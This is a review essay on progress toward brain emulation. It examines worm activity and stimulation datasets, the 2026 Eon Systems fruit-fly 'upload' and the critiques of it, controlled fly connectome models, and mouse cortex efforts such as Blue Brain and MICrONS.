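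Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model has captured the worm's nervous system, since a flexible enough controller can learn to move a body. Researchers warned of this in 2026 by connecting a worm's network to a simulated fly's body.

### Recording from a worm

The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons at once, for minutes at a time. Schons reports about half for worms held still and less than a third for worms that crawl freely, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dataset from about 60 freely moving worms that covers roughly 150 neurons in the head, which would also be about half. Crawling worms are harder to record because the head swings nearly twice its width every second and the body coils into shapes that tracking software cannot follow.

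Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that pooled recordings from 284 undisturbed worms and trained artificial neural networks to forecast the recorded activity. The forecasts stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. From how quickly the errors fell as data was added, they calculate that forecasts of about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A model that achieved this would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

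### Stimulating neurons one by one

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure causal effects directly to find each neuron's input-output function, the rule that relates its output to the activity of the cells that influence it. In one version of the plan, researchers would engineer worms so that every neuron had a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein. A flash of light would then activate about two neurons in a typical worm while researchers observed the others through a microscope. The protein would be in different neurons in different worms, so testing enough worms would cover all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

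They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that this would take 900,000 seconds of recording, such as 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. They also tested the idea on an artificial network of 100 neurons. Longer recordings improved predictions somewhat, but stimulating the network while recording improved them far more.

Randi and colleagues at Princeton had already done part of this work in the worm's head. They held 113 worms still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded how the other neurons responded. They measured 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,314 showed a reliable response under a strict statistical test. Most of the others remain undecided, because a separate test did not show that they lacked a connection.

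The team then simulated the same experiment using the connectome and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. The predictions had an R² below zero, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they were less accurate than assuming the average response for every pair. Agreement was still poor after the team fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the data without adding new ones.

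Experiments on mutant worms explained part of the mismatch between the wiring and the neurons' responses. The mutants cannot properly release the packets that carry neuropeptides and some other chemicals, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better than those of normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded reliably to the first in normal worms but not meaningfully in the mutants. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet activating it produced strong responses in several neurons that it should barely affect based on the connectome.

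This is the best evidence so far that a map of the worm's wiring is not enough to predict its activity. Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation, which had to assume how fast the neurons respond. Neuropeptides may also matter less for rapid signalling in larger brains, where they must drift farther.

The measured responses predicted which of a worm's neurons are active together without stimulation better than the connectome did, especially when the team assumed that just six neurons drove the rest. However, the team picked those six because they gave the best fit.

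The experiment recorded at most about 270,000 seconds of activity, less than a third of what Haspel and colleagues think a full model needs. It covered only the head of motionless worms, and activating one neuron at a time cannot show how a cell combines several inputs. Modellers still rely on it. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (October 2026) uses 23,180 of its neuron pairs as the measured responses for a worm model.

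The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that future experiments should stimulate and record from a worm, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. Existing datasets on activity, wiring and molecules come from different worms, which makes it hard to connect a neuron's structure with its behaviour. The plan by Haspel and colleagues would also leave out learning, which takes longer than their recordings. If it succeeded completely, it would produce a simulated worm that behaves realistically for some minutes but does not learn.

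### The larval zebrafish

The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, over 300 times as many as the worm, but researchers can record a larger share of them. The larva is transparent, and because it breathes through its skin for its first two weeks, it can live with its head fixed in gel under a microscope. In 2013 a team recorded around 80 percent of the brain's neurons once a second.

Imaging once a second is far too slow to catch single spikes, because some of the fish's neurons fire bursts at 40 to 50 spikes a second. The images also show calcium, which enters a neuron when it fires and lingers afterwards. A faster method uses proteins that respond to voltage. It has reached 200 images a second across a quarter to a third of the brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues found published data from only one fish.

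Slow imaging misses less in the worm, because its neurons mostly signal gradually. The fish offers broader coverage, but the worm's neurons have names and experimenters can activate them one at a time. Researchers do not yet have a complete recording matched to a connectome from the same individual for either animal. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected one within about a year for a zebrafish in which researchers had already recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons.

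### Too hard, or never properly tried?

The worm's history may show that emulation is harder than its advocates thought. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project to study living worms with optogenetics, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if worm emulation were still an open problem in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, and the problem is still open.

The other explanation for the lack of a faithful emulation is that few people have tried, and those who did lacked the necessary measurements. Haspel and colleagues say of OpenWorm that "Data was the limiting factor all along". Researchers did not use optogenetics in the worm until 2005, and reliable ways to identify every neuron in a living animal came much later. Most research on neural circuits uses mice, and worm laboratories usually win grants for narrower questions than emulating the whole animal. No institute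 is dedicated to emulating the worm, although OpenWorm's longtime leader has called for one.

The second reading explains the failed models better. Their builders had to guess or fit most of the neurons' parameters, so the failures are weak evidence about what a model with well-measured parameters could do. A project with 900 worms is also modest by the standards of modern biology.

But the missing data suggest that the task is harder than some advocates hoped. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom envisioned deducing what neurons do from a detailed scan. Nobody can yet do this even in the worm, the most thoroughly mapped animal, and the Princeton results show that the scan would have to include molecules as well as wiring.

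Haspel and colleagues accept that it seems infeasible to stimulate every input to a human cortical neuron, which may have 10,000 inputs. They hope instead to learn from the worm how to predict a neuron's behaviour from a scan that labels its molecules, and then to apply those rules to larger brains. For emulating a human brain, whether this approach works matters more than whether the worm itself is ever emulated. A fair test would be to scan a worm that wasn't used to work out the rules, build a model from the scan alone, and check whether the model responds to new stimuli as that worm did.

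## The fruit fly: what the 2026 "upload" did and did not show

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a simulated fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, while dots in the shape of a brain flickered beside it. A fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as a worm's entire nervous system, and nobody had yet built a faithful emulation of the worm. The brain model behind the video dated from 2024, and the experiments that accompanied the model are better evidence of what a wiring diagram can do than the video is.

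### A brain model with one adjustable number

The wiring came from FlyWire, a consortium that published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain in October 2024. The finished map has about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. People spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of the neurons, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

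Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a release of this map with 127,400 neurons into a running model. Every neuron in it is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a voltage v and a total synaptic input g:

20 ms × dv/dt = −(v − v_rest) + g

5 ms × dg/dt = −g

The resting voltage is −52 millivolts. If v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and ignores its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each neuron downstream by

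Δg = s × n × 0.275 millivolts

Here n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and s is +1 if the first neuron excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it. Software predicts from the microscope images which neurotransmitter a neuron releases. The model treats GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and all other neurotransmitters as excitatory.

The input g fades four times as fast as the voltage v responds, so a spike through a single synapse raises v by only about 0.04 millivolts. For a resting neuron to fire, v must rise by 7 millivolts, which would take about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once.

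Shiu and colleagues took nearly all of these values from earlier work on flies. They chose the model's one free parameter, 0.275, so that the motor neuron for feeding reached roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. To reproduce this, the team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the mouthparts fire at random times, at a set average rate. Every other neuron in the model starts out silent and fires only if enough spikes reach it. When the sensory neurons fired 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 times a second the number rose to 455, still less than half a percent of the brain.

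One of the responding neurons, MN9, is a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The MN9 on the side opposite the active sensory neurons fired more strongly than the one on the same side. This fits earlier experiments in which flies that tasted food on one side bent the proboscis towards it.

The team had used MN9's response to sugar to set the free parameter, so the response itself was not a prediction. It did depend on the wiring. When the team shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them for the real wiring. (The real wiring had some advantage here, because the team had chosen the constant to suit it.)

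Next the team activated or silenced the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time. It found 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could make MN9 fire without sugar. For 14 of these, silencing the neuron weakened MN9's response to sugar by at least a fifth. Earlier laboratory work had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight can drive MN9. It also identified three of the five types that a fly needs to respond to sugar.

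The model failed to predict that activating the cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis. Phantom probably does this by inhibiting a neuron that would otherwise hold the movement back. In the model that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type that appears to signal with neuropeptides, which the connectome does not show.

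The most impressive results were predictions of facts that nobody knew beforehand. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though too weakly to overcome a strong taste of sugar, and experiments on flies confirmed both points. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. Someone who counted only direct synapses would probably have expected both groups to do so.

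### The 91 and 95 percent figures

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments and found that 91 percent were correct. Typical predictions were that a certain cell type would respond to water, or that activating it would move the proboscis. Nearly all concerned feeding or antennal grooming, and none concerned a sequence of behaviour over time.

Most of the 164 predictions came from one experiment. The team used light to activate 106 cell types, one at a time, in living flies and watched for movement of the rostrum, the segment that MN9 lifts. The model had predicted movement for 11 of these types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of them produced some. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent.

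This is almost certainly the source of the claim that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", which appears in a post by Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross that Human Progress reproduces. Only 14 of the 106 cell types moved the rostrum, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model was much better than that at identifying the cell types that did move it, since 10 of its 11 positive predictions were right, but the overall percentage hardly shows this. When the team left this experiment out, the remaining predictions were 84 percent accurate.

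The results did not depend much on the exact value of the free parameter. Raising or lowering it by 30 percent left accuracy at 88 or 85 percent. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and when the team treated it as excitatory, the model no longer reproduced the way bitter tastes suppress feeding.

### How Eon's fly worked

Shiu now heads engineering at Eon. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan. The system repeats four steps:

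1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Contact with food activates taste neurons, and "virtual dust" activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands such as "faster" or "turn left".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

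Eon concedes that exchanging information only every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

Most of the output neurons that Eon reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. In Eon's system, oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, MN9 starts feeding, and a few others start grooming. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and they act in groups. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine.

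The leg movements came from controllers that their designers had already trained to imitate walking flies. Eon changed these controllers only slightly. The brain model could trigger walking, but it did not compute where to place each foot.

| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which brain neurons connect, and through how many synapses | FlyWire connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Software predictions from the same images |
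| Strength of a single synapse | One constant, fitted to the sugar response |
| Electrical properties of neurons | Earlier fly research, with the same values for every neuron |
| Which sensory neurons detect dust or sugar | Earlier experiments on flies |
| How strongly each stimulus drives them | Chosen by hand |
| Which output neurons control the body | Chosen by hand, guided by earlier experiments |
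| How much their firing changes speed or direction | Chosen by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

Vision came from a separate model of 64 types of visual neuron, built from the connectome and trained on a visual task. Eon fed this model's activity into the brain model but describes the result as "somewhat decorative", because it had little influence on what the fly did. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the brain activity seen lighting up in the video was this visual activity. Viewers could easily have mistaken it for the activity controlling the fly.

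Eon lists many things its fly lacks. The fly has no hunger, arousal or hormones, so it always responds to a stimulus in the same way. It does not learn. Its neurons have no dendrites in which separate signals could interact, and it has no nerve cord. The brain model can activate neurons that trigger escape from an approaching object, but Eon had not yet connected them to the body.

### The claim and the caveats

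Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). The 91% figure comes from the 2024 paper, so it describes predictions from a brain model without a body. No published measurement compares the embodied fly's behaviour with a real fly's.

Andregg acknowledged in the same announcement that the scan had covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons that move the body, and that the simulated fly could not form long-term memories. In its technical account two days later, the company warned readers not to take the demonstration as proof that a fly's wiring is enough to reproduce everything the animal does. Shiu told a reporter that the simulated fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model", according to The Transmitter's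 *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

The company's engineers and its critics therefore agree on most of the facts about what Eon built, but disagree about the word "upload". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Preserving Hope, argues that the word implies that a particular animal now exists in a new medium. Andregg answered such criticism by saying that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that, if so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as was every other model that uses anatomical wiring, so the word no longer marks an achievement.

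By the definitions used here, Eon's fly is not an upload or even a minimal brain emulation, because a minimal emulation must have diverse cell types and all of this model's neurons are identical. Its wiring comes from an individual fly, but nobody has shown that the model preserves anything that fly had learned.

The essay also argues, more damagingly, that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a similar-looking demonstration without any connectome. Carboncopies adds that Eon's virtual world presented one task at a time, so the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

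Despite these objections, the brain model's pathways from sugar to feeding and from touch to grooming presumably worked in the video as they had before. Shiu and colleagues had tested these pathways in living flies. But the video could not have revealed a failure, so it adds little to the evidence from 2024. Outsiders also could not test the system themselves. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released the code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the link between brain and body.

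### A worm's network walks a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx*, which describes a model that walks like a fly but has the wiring of a worm. They had started the project the previous December and hurried to finish it when the video appeared.

The team built a network from the connections among the worm's 302 neurons and left those connections fixed. Readings from 148 sensors in a simulated fly's legs and trunk went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The team trained only this last network, using deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to reward movements that matched those of real flies.

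The fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for using them. The trained network had learned to produce walking from whatever signals the worm network supplied. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like an animal without resembling it biologically.

The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 and assessed the work as "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim as "solid". But the reviewers identified a serious gap. Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they didn't try one. A reviewer asked them to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of itself or some other simple system. Without such a control, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring helped.

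It may have helped that worms crawl with a rhythmic, wave-like motion and walking is also rhythmic. Two reviewers suggested that the trained network might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to legs. If so, the same approach might not work for other behaviour, such as navigating by sight. One of these reviewers also asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known it from the start.

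The sphinx differs from Eon's system in how it connects the brain model to the body. Brunton's team trained a network to turn neural activity directly into leg movements, whereas Eon connected its brain model by hand to controllers that could already walk. The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning, which conflicts with Eon's statement that it chose the connections by hand. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since engineers often use reinforcement learning to train controllers to imitate recorded movement. Either way, the brain model had little to do with how the legs moved, because the ability to walk came from the trained network in the sphinx and from the ready-made controllers in Eon's fly.

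### The nerve cord and the game-playing flies

On 3 September 2026 the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners published a map of a male fly's central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals*). The map covers the brain and nerve cord and includes 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) had presented a similar map of a female fly a few months earlier.

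The cord contains 15,000 to 20,000 neurons, depending on the count, including the motor neurons that drive the legs. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals into it from the brain, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. The study of the female found that the strongest influences on a motor neuron come mainly from sensory cells in the same part of the body. A leg's movements therefore depend heavily on local circuits that respond to sensory signals from that leg. A model of the brain alone leaves these circuits out, so its builders must supply another way to move the legs, as Eon did. With the cord included, a modeller can follow a signal from a sense organ through the brain to a motor neuron in a single animal. The link from motor neurons to muscles still has to come from other data.

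Within days of the release, people posted videos of the male fly's nervous system playing the shooting game Doom and the virtual-reality rhythm game Beat Saber, and controlling a robot. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not form a complete loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber video acknowledged that he had trained the system heavily on a single song. It could not play others and made little use of visual input.

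Other projects attached a flexible trained program to the connectome, as in the digital sphinx, or trained the strengths of the connectome's synapses. With enough training, many networks can learn a game, so we learn little about the fly's wiring when one succeeds. The same caution applies to research systems such as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses a fly connectome as the layout of a trained controller. That layout may be useful, but to show this, researchers would have to train equally large networks with other layouts for comparison.

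### Rhythm and coordination

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the control missing from the sphinx study, using models with no trained connections. They built models of the leg circuits from two male connectomes, each with about 10,000 neurons, and drove them through a pair of descending neurons that start a fly walking. They compared each model with 30 rewired networks, some of which kept much of the original structure. They searched equally hard for settings that suited each network, real or rewired.

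They measured how well opposing muscles alternate, since a leg joint can move back and forth only if one group of muscles relaxes while the other contracts. For each of 20 opposing pairs, they calculated the correlation ρ between the activity of the motor neurons on the two sides. The score is

S = average of −ρ over the 20 pairs

where a pair counts as zero unless both sides are clearly active. Perfect alternation gives a score of 1, and muscles that always pull together give −1.

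Many of the rewired networks produced rhythms, and some were at least as rhythmic as the real network (9 of the 30 in one comparison and 14 in the other). But none coordinated the muscles as well. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17 for coordination, while the best rewired ones scored 0.14 and 0.08. When Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons, the neurons stayed active but coordination disappeared.

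This partly answers the reviewer who asked how to recognise a meaningless model. A rhythm is weak evidence that the real wiring matters, because many networks produce one, but coordination between opposing muscles is much better evidence. The result comes from models without a body or sensory feedback, and it depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory.

### An untrained nervous system in a body

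In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put a whole nervous system into a body without training it. They used the female map, with 172,433 units, and kept every parameter from Shiu's model, including the 0.275 millivolt value.

Before adding the body, the team tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using success criteria they had written down in advance. Seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of the target neuron's input synapses. Some failures had identifiable causes. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate its motor neuron, because the map leaves out an electrical connection that partly joins the two in a real fly. The pathway worked once the team added that connection by hand.

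Sugar still activated MN9, but only weakly. Driving the sensory neurons 100 times a second, the rate Shiu's team had used to set the constant, produced no response in the new map. This may be partly because the software detects fewer synapses in this map, at least in some cell types. A constant fitted to one fly's connectome may therefore need adjusting for another's.

Twenty simulated flies with the NeuroMechFly body searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, many of them behind walls, and reached 95 percent of the sources. When the team rewired the network so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, the flies reached 18 percent. The team also turned flies 30 degrees at the start and replayed the leg commands from successful runs with the senses switched off. These flies reached 2 percent, so the original flies had not simply been following a fixed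 route.

These are the controls that Eon's demonstration lacked, but the 95 percent still overstates what the network did. The network determined whether to approach an odour, but the fly turned left or right according to a rule that Minnick and colleagues wrote by hand. The rule compares the odour on each side and multiplies the resulting turn by a single number from the network, which represents how attractive the odour is. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, a region that flies use to learn about odours, the flies stopped finding food. When the researchers then fixed the number at a constant value, the flies found all the food again.

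The team also switched off its steering rules and let the cord's motor neurons move the body. Activating DNa02 on one side should turn a fly towards that side, as Eon's interface assumes, but in an otherwise silent network it turned the fly the other way. In a real fly, this neuron steers partly by reducing activity in the legs on its own side, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. With some background activity from the odour sensors, DNa02 turned the fly correctly when activated on the right but not on the left. An interface that translates DNa02's firing directly into a turn would have hidden this failure.

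Minnick and colleagues also added a simple form of learning. When an odour came with a punishment signal, synapses from active cells in the mushroom body weakened. All 20 simulated flies approached the odour before training, and none reached it afterwards. But the punishment signal had the same effect without the odour, so the flies hadn't learned to connect the two. About two-thirds of the relevant cells fired whether or not there was an odour, whereas only 5 to 10 percent respond to an odour in a real fly. After the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of the original, the flies avoided the odour only if it had accompanied the punishment. The team had to use knowledge of how living flies behave to correct the wiring diagram before the simulated flies could learn this connection.

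### Tests for a fly emulation

Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is. The experiments since March suggest several requirements for such a framework.

Any demonstration of behaviour needs controls. Experimenters should replace the brain model in turn with a rewired network, a random network and a short script of rules, while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. If they train or adjust parts of the system, they should do the same with each substitute. If the fly behaves just as well after the swap, its behaviour is not evidence for the brain model.

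Carboncopies argues that the main test of an emulation should be whether its neural activity matches a living brain's. A fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulation's ring should do the same, and its other circuits should match recordings from living flies, including flies that are not performing a task. Existing brain models would fail the comparison with idle flies, because the neurons in Shiu's model are silent without input, whereas living brains remain active.

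An emulation should also respond as a living fly does when researchers activate or silence a type of cell. Shiu and colleagues tested this by manipulating the same cell types in their model and in living flies, then comparing the results. Researchers running such tests should record their predictions beforehand and report how well a simple guess would have scored. So far the tests have mostly covered reflexes lasting about a second. An emulation would have to pass them for courtship, navigation and conflicts between feeding and avoiding danger, in surroundings its builders had not prepared for it.

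An upload should also preserve what the particular fly had learned. A laboratory could test this by training a fly to avoid one of two odours, scanning its nervous system and giving the scan to modellers without telling them which odour it was. Their model should avoid the same odour. Current methods would probably fail this test even with a perfect wiring diagram. Flies learn to avoid an odour partly by weakening existing synapses, and a model that gives every synapse the same strength would lose the memory unless the number of synapses had also changed.

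## The mouse: from the Blue Brain Project to a cubic millimetre of cortex

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and nobody has mapped how all of them connect. Modellers of the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, have therefore taken two approaches. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland inferred plausible connections from rules, which allows large models, while the MICrONS consortium in the United States mapped the real connections in a small piece of tissue.

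### What the two big projects promised

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded Blue Brain at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and led it from 2005 until it closed at the end of 2024. According to its own summary, the project, which the Swiss government funded, aimed to build the first biologically detailed simulations of the mouse brain. Markram also wanted to simulate a human brain, and in 2009 he told a conference that this was possible within ten years. In January 2013 the European Commission selected his Human Brain Project for a grant of more than 1 billion euros over a decade. The World Economic Forum's *Henry Markram* gives the Human Brain Project's goal as "a computerized simulation of the human brain".

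The Human Brain Project did not build one. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and its management, and the project later turned towards shared data and software. Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion* credits it with over 3,000 publications and more than 160 digital tools. Its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online collection of brain atlases, data and modelling software. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says outside experts found the project had significantly advanced neuroscience. That may well be right, but it is a much more modest achievement than Markram had promised.

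Blue Brain, by contrast, declared its mission accomplished in *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, meaning that it had overcome most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. Its models are detailed for most parts of the mouse brain and simplified for the less familiar ones. The project also lists simulating the whole mouse brain among its achievements. However, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote nine months after the project closed that mouse models were still limited to particular circuits or regions, and the Allen Institute in Seattle gave a similar account in May 2026. Neither project could have produced even a minimal brain emulation, which requires a synapse-level connectome.

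### A piece of rat cortex, wired by rule

Blue Brain's best-known model is of rat cortex. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, in the area that handles touch on the hind limb, with about 31,000 neurons. The team stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain and traced the full shapes of 1,009. They sorted neurons into 55 types by shape and 11 by firing pattern, which gave 207 combinations, then filled the virtual volume with copies and slight variations of the traced cells.

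The team had no map of the connections between these cells, so it inferred them in four steps:

1. Find every place where one neuron's axon passes close enough to another neuron to form a synapse. There were about 638 million.
2. Remove a random share of these contacts.
3. Remove connections that consist of too few contacts, because connected neurons usually share several synapses.
4. Remove more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons and the proportion of connected pairs match laboratory measurements.

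About 37 million synapses remained, or one in 17 of the original contacts. They joined 8 million pairs of neurons.

The dendrites had room for another 147 million synapses, which the team assigned to axons arriving from elsewhere in the brain. The modelled neurons therefore supplied only a fifth of their own input. The total of 184 million synapses was very close to the 182 million that the team estimated for a similar volume using electron microscopy. This agreement supports the number of synapses but is little evidence of which neurons they connect, since a network with different connections could have had the same total.

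Blue Brain published its last version of the model in January 2026. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes its structure, and *Part II* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its activity. The model has 4.2 million neurons joined by 13.2 billion synapses and covers all of the rat's main touch cortex except the part that serves the whiskers.

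Isbister and colleagues adjusted ten numbers to make the network behave like living cortex. Nine control the strength of the input that groups of neurons receive from the rest of the brain, and the tenth controls its noise level. The team then recreated five laboratory experiments, two of which it had also used for calibration. The model matched the timing of each layer's response to a whisker flick to within milliseconds, and reproduced some effects of switching chosen neurons on or off with light.

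### The argument over Blue Brain's method

Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the objections of the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who wrote that the method produces "realistic instantiations of possible connectomes". The wiring is statistically similar to a rat's but may not match any real rat's. They add that, as with other fitted models, a match with recordings is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. The model's builders also had to use data from mice, adult animals and other parts of the cortex. Some tests used whisker responses, although the model leaves out the whisker region.

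The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex shows that a model can match recorded firing rates and still get other activity wrong. It contains about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons, and its builders adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at the rates they had recorded in living mice. Another team later found that the pattern of electrical currents across the model's layers did not match recordings. To correct this, the team had to change the strengths of some connections and add feedback from other areas.

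Isbister and colleagues reply that they guard against this problem by measuring parameters directly wherever they can. Once they have fitted the strength of a synapse to recordings from pairs of cells, they never change it to improve the whole network's behaviour. With only ten numbers left to adjust, they have little room to force a match. Markram and colleagues add that researchers may not need to measure every parameter, because known facts about a tissue limit the values that the unmeasured parameters can take.

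Defenders can also point out that other researchers have found the models useful. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* calls the 2015 model "groundbreaking", and *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* uses 210,000 neurons from the later model to study the origin of a signal that electrodes record from the scalp.

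Reimann and colleagues compared their inferred wiring with real wiring from the MICrONS data, and both sides can draw support from the results. The rules correctly predicted which parts of other cells one class of inhibitory neuron connects to, and the team found no sign that excitatory neurons needed extra rules. But two other classes of inhibitory neuron had preferences that the rules missed. When the team rewired the model to include them, its inhibitory neurons received more inhibition and needed stronger outside input to fire at realistic rates. The original model had therefore reached realistic firing rates with partly wrong wiring, as the critics had feared. But the team could find and correct the error because the model specified every connection.

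Better rules would still produce only a model of a typical rat. Blue Brain acknowledges that its models hold average information and are not exact twins of any particular brain. They can help researchers study how cortex works, but they contain nothing that an individual animal learned.

### One cubic millimetre, recorded and then mapped

The MICrONS consortium began in 2016 with money from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse, during 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. They then removed a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, sliced it and imaged it with electron microscopes. The images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes). The tissue contains an estimated 120,000 neurons, and software has found 523 million synapses in it. The consortium published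 its main results in 2025.

Unlike Blue Brain, MICrONS gives researchers both the activity and the actual wiring of the same mammalian cells. But the wiring map is far from finished. By January 2025, people had corrected the traced axons of about 1,700 neurons, or 1.4 percent of the total, which gave over 500,000 verified connections. The recordings covered only excitatory neurons and took 6 to 10 images a second, too slow to separate individual spikes in many cells.

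A cubic millimetre is also only about 1/440 of a mouse's brain. Electron microscopy shows axons entering the volume from outside, but researchers can only speculate about which neurons they come from, as Reimann and colleagues note. A model of the volume would therefore need invented input, as Blue Brain's did.

Researchers can't yet record the whole brain in the same way. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The widest recordings have captured about a million neurons near the surface, twice a second, in mice with their heads held still. Microscopes light enough for a freely moving mouse to carry can record about a thousand at once. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that emulating a mouse will depend on predicting how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Datasets like MICrONS matter because researchers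 can use them to learn how to make these predictions and then check the results against cells they have recorded.

### A digital twin without the wiring

Researchers have also built a "digital twin" of the mouse's visual cortex, an artificial neural network that predicts how the cortex's neurons respond to a film. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the version that Eric Wang and colleagues published in 2025, which used 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons, made while mice watched natural scenes. Wang's team also applied the method to the MICrONS mouse.

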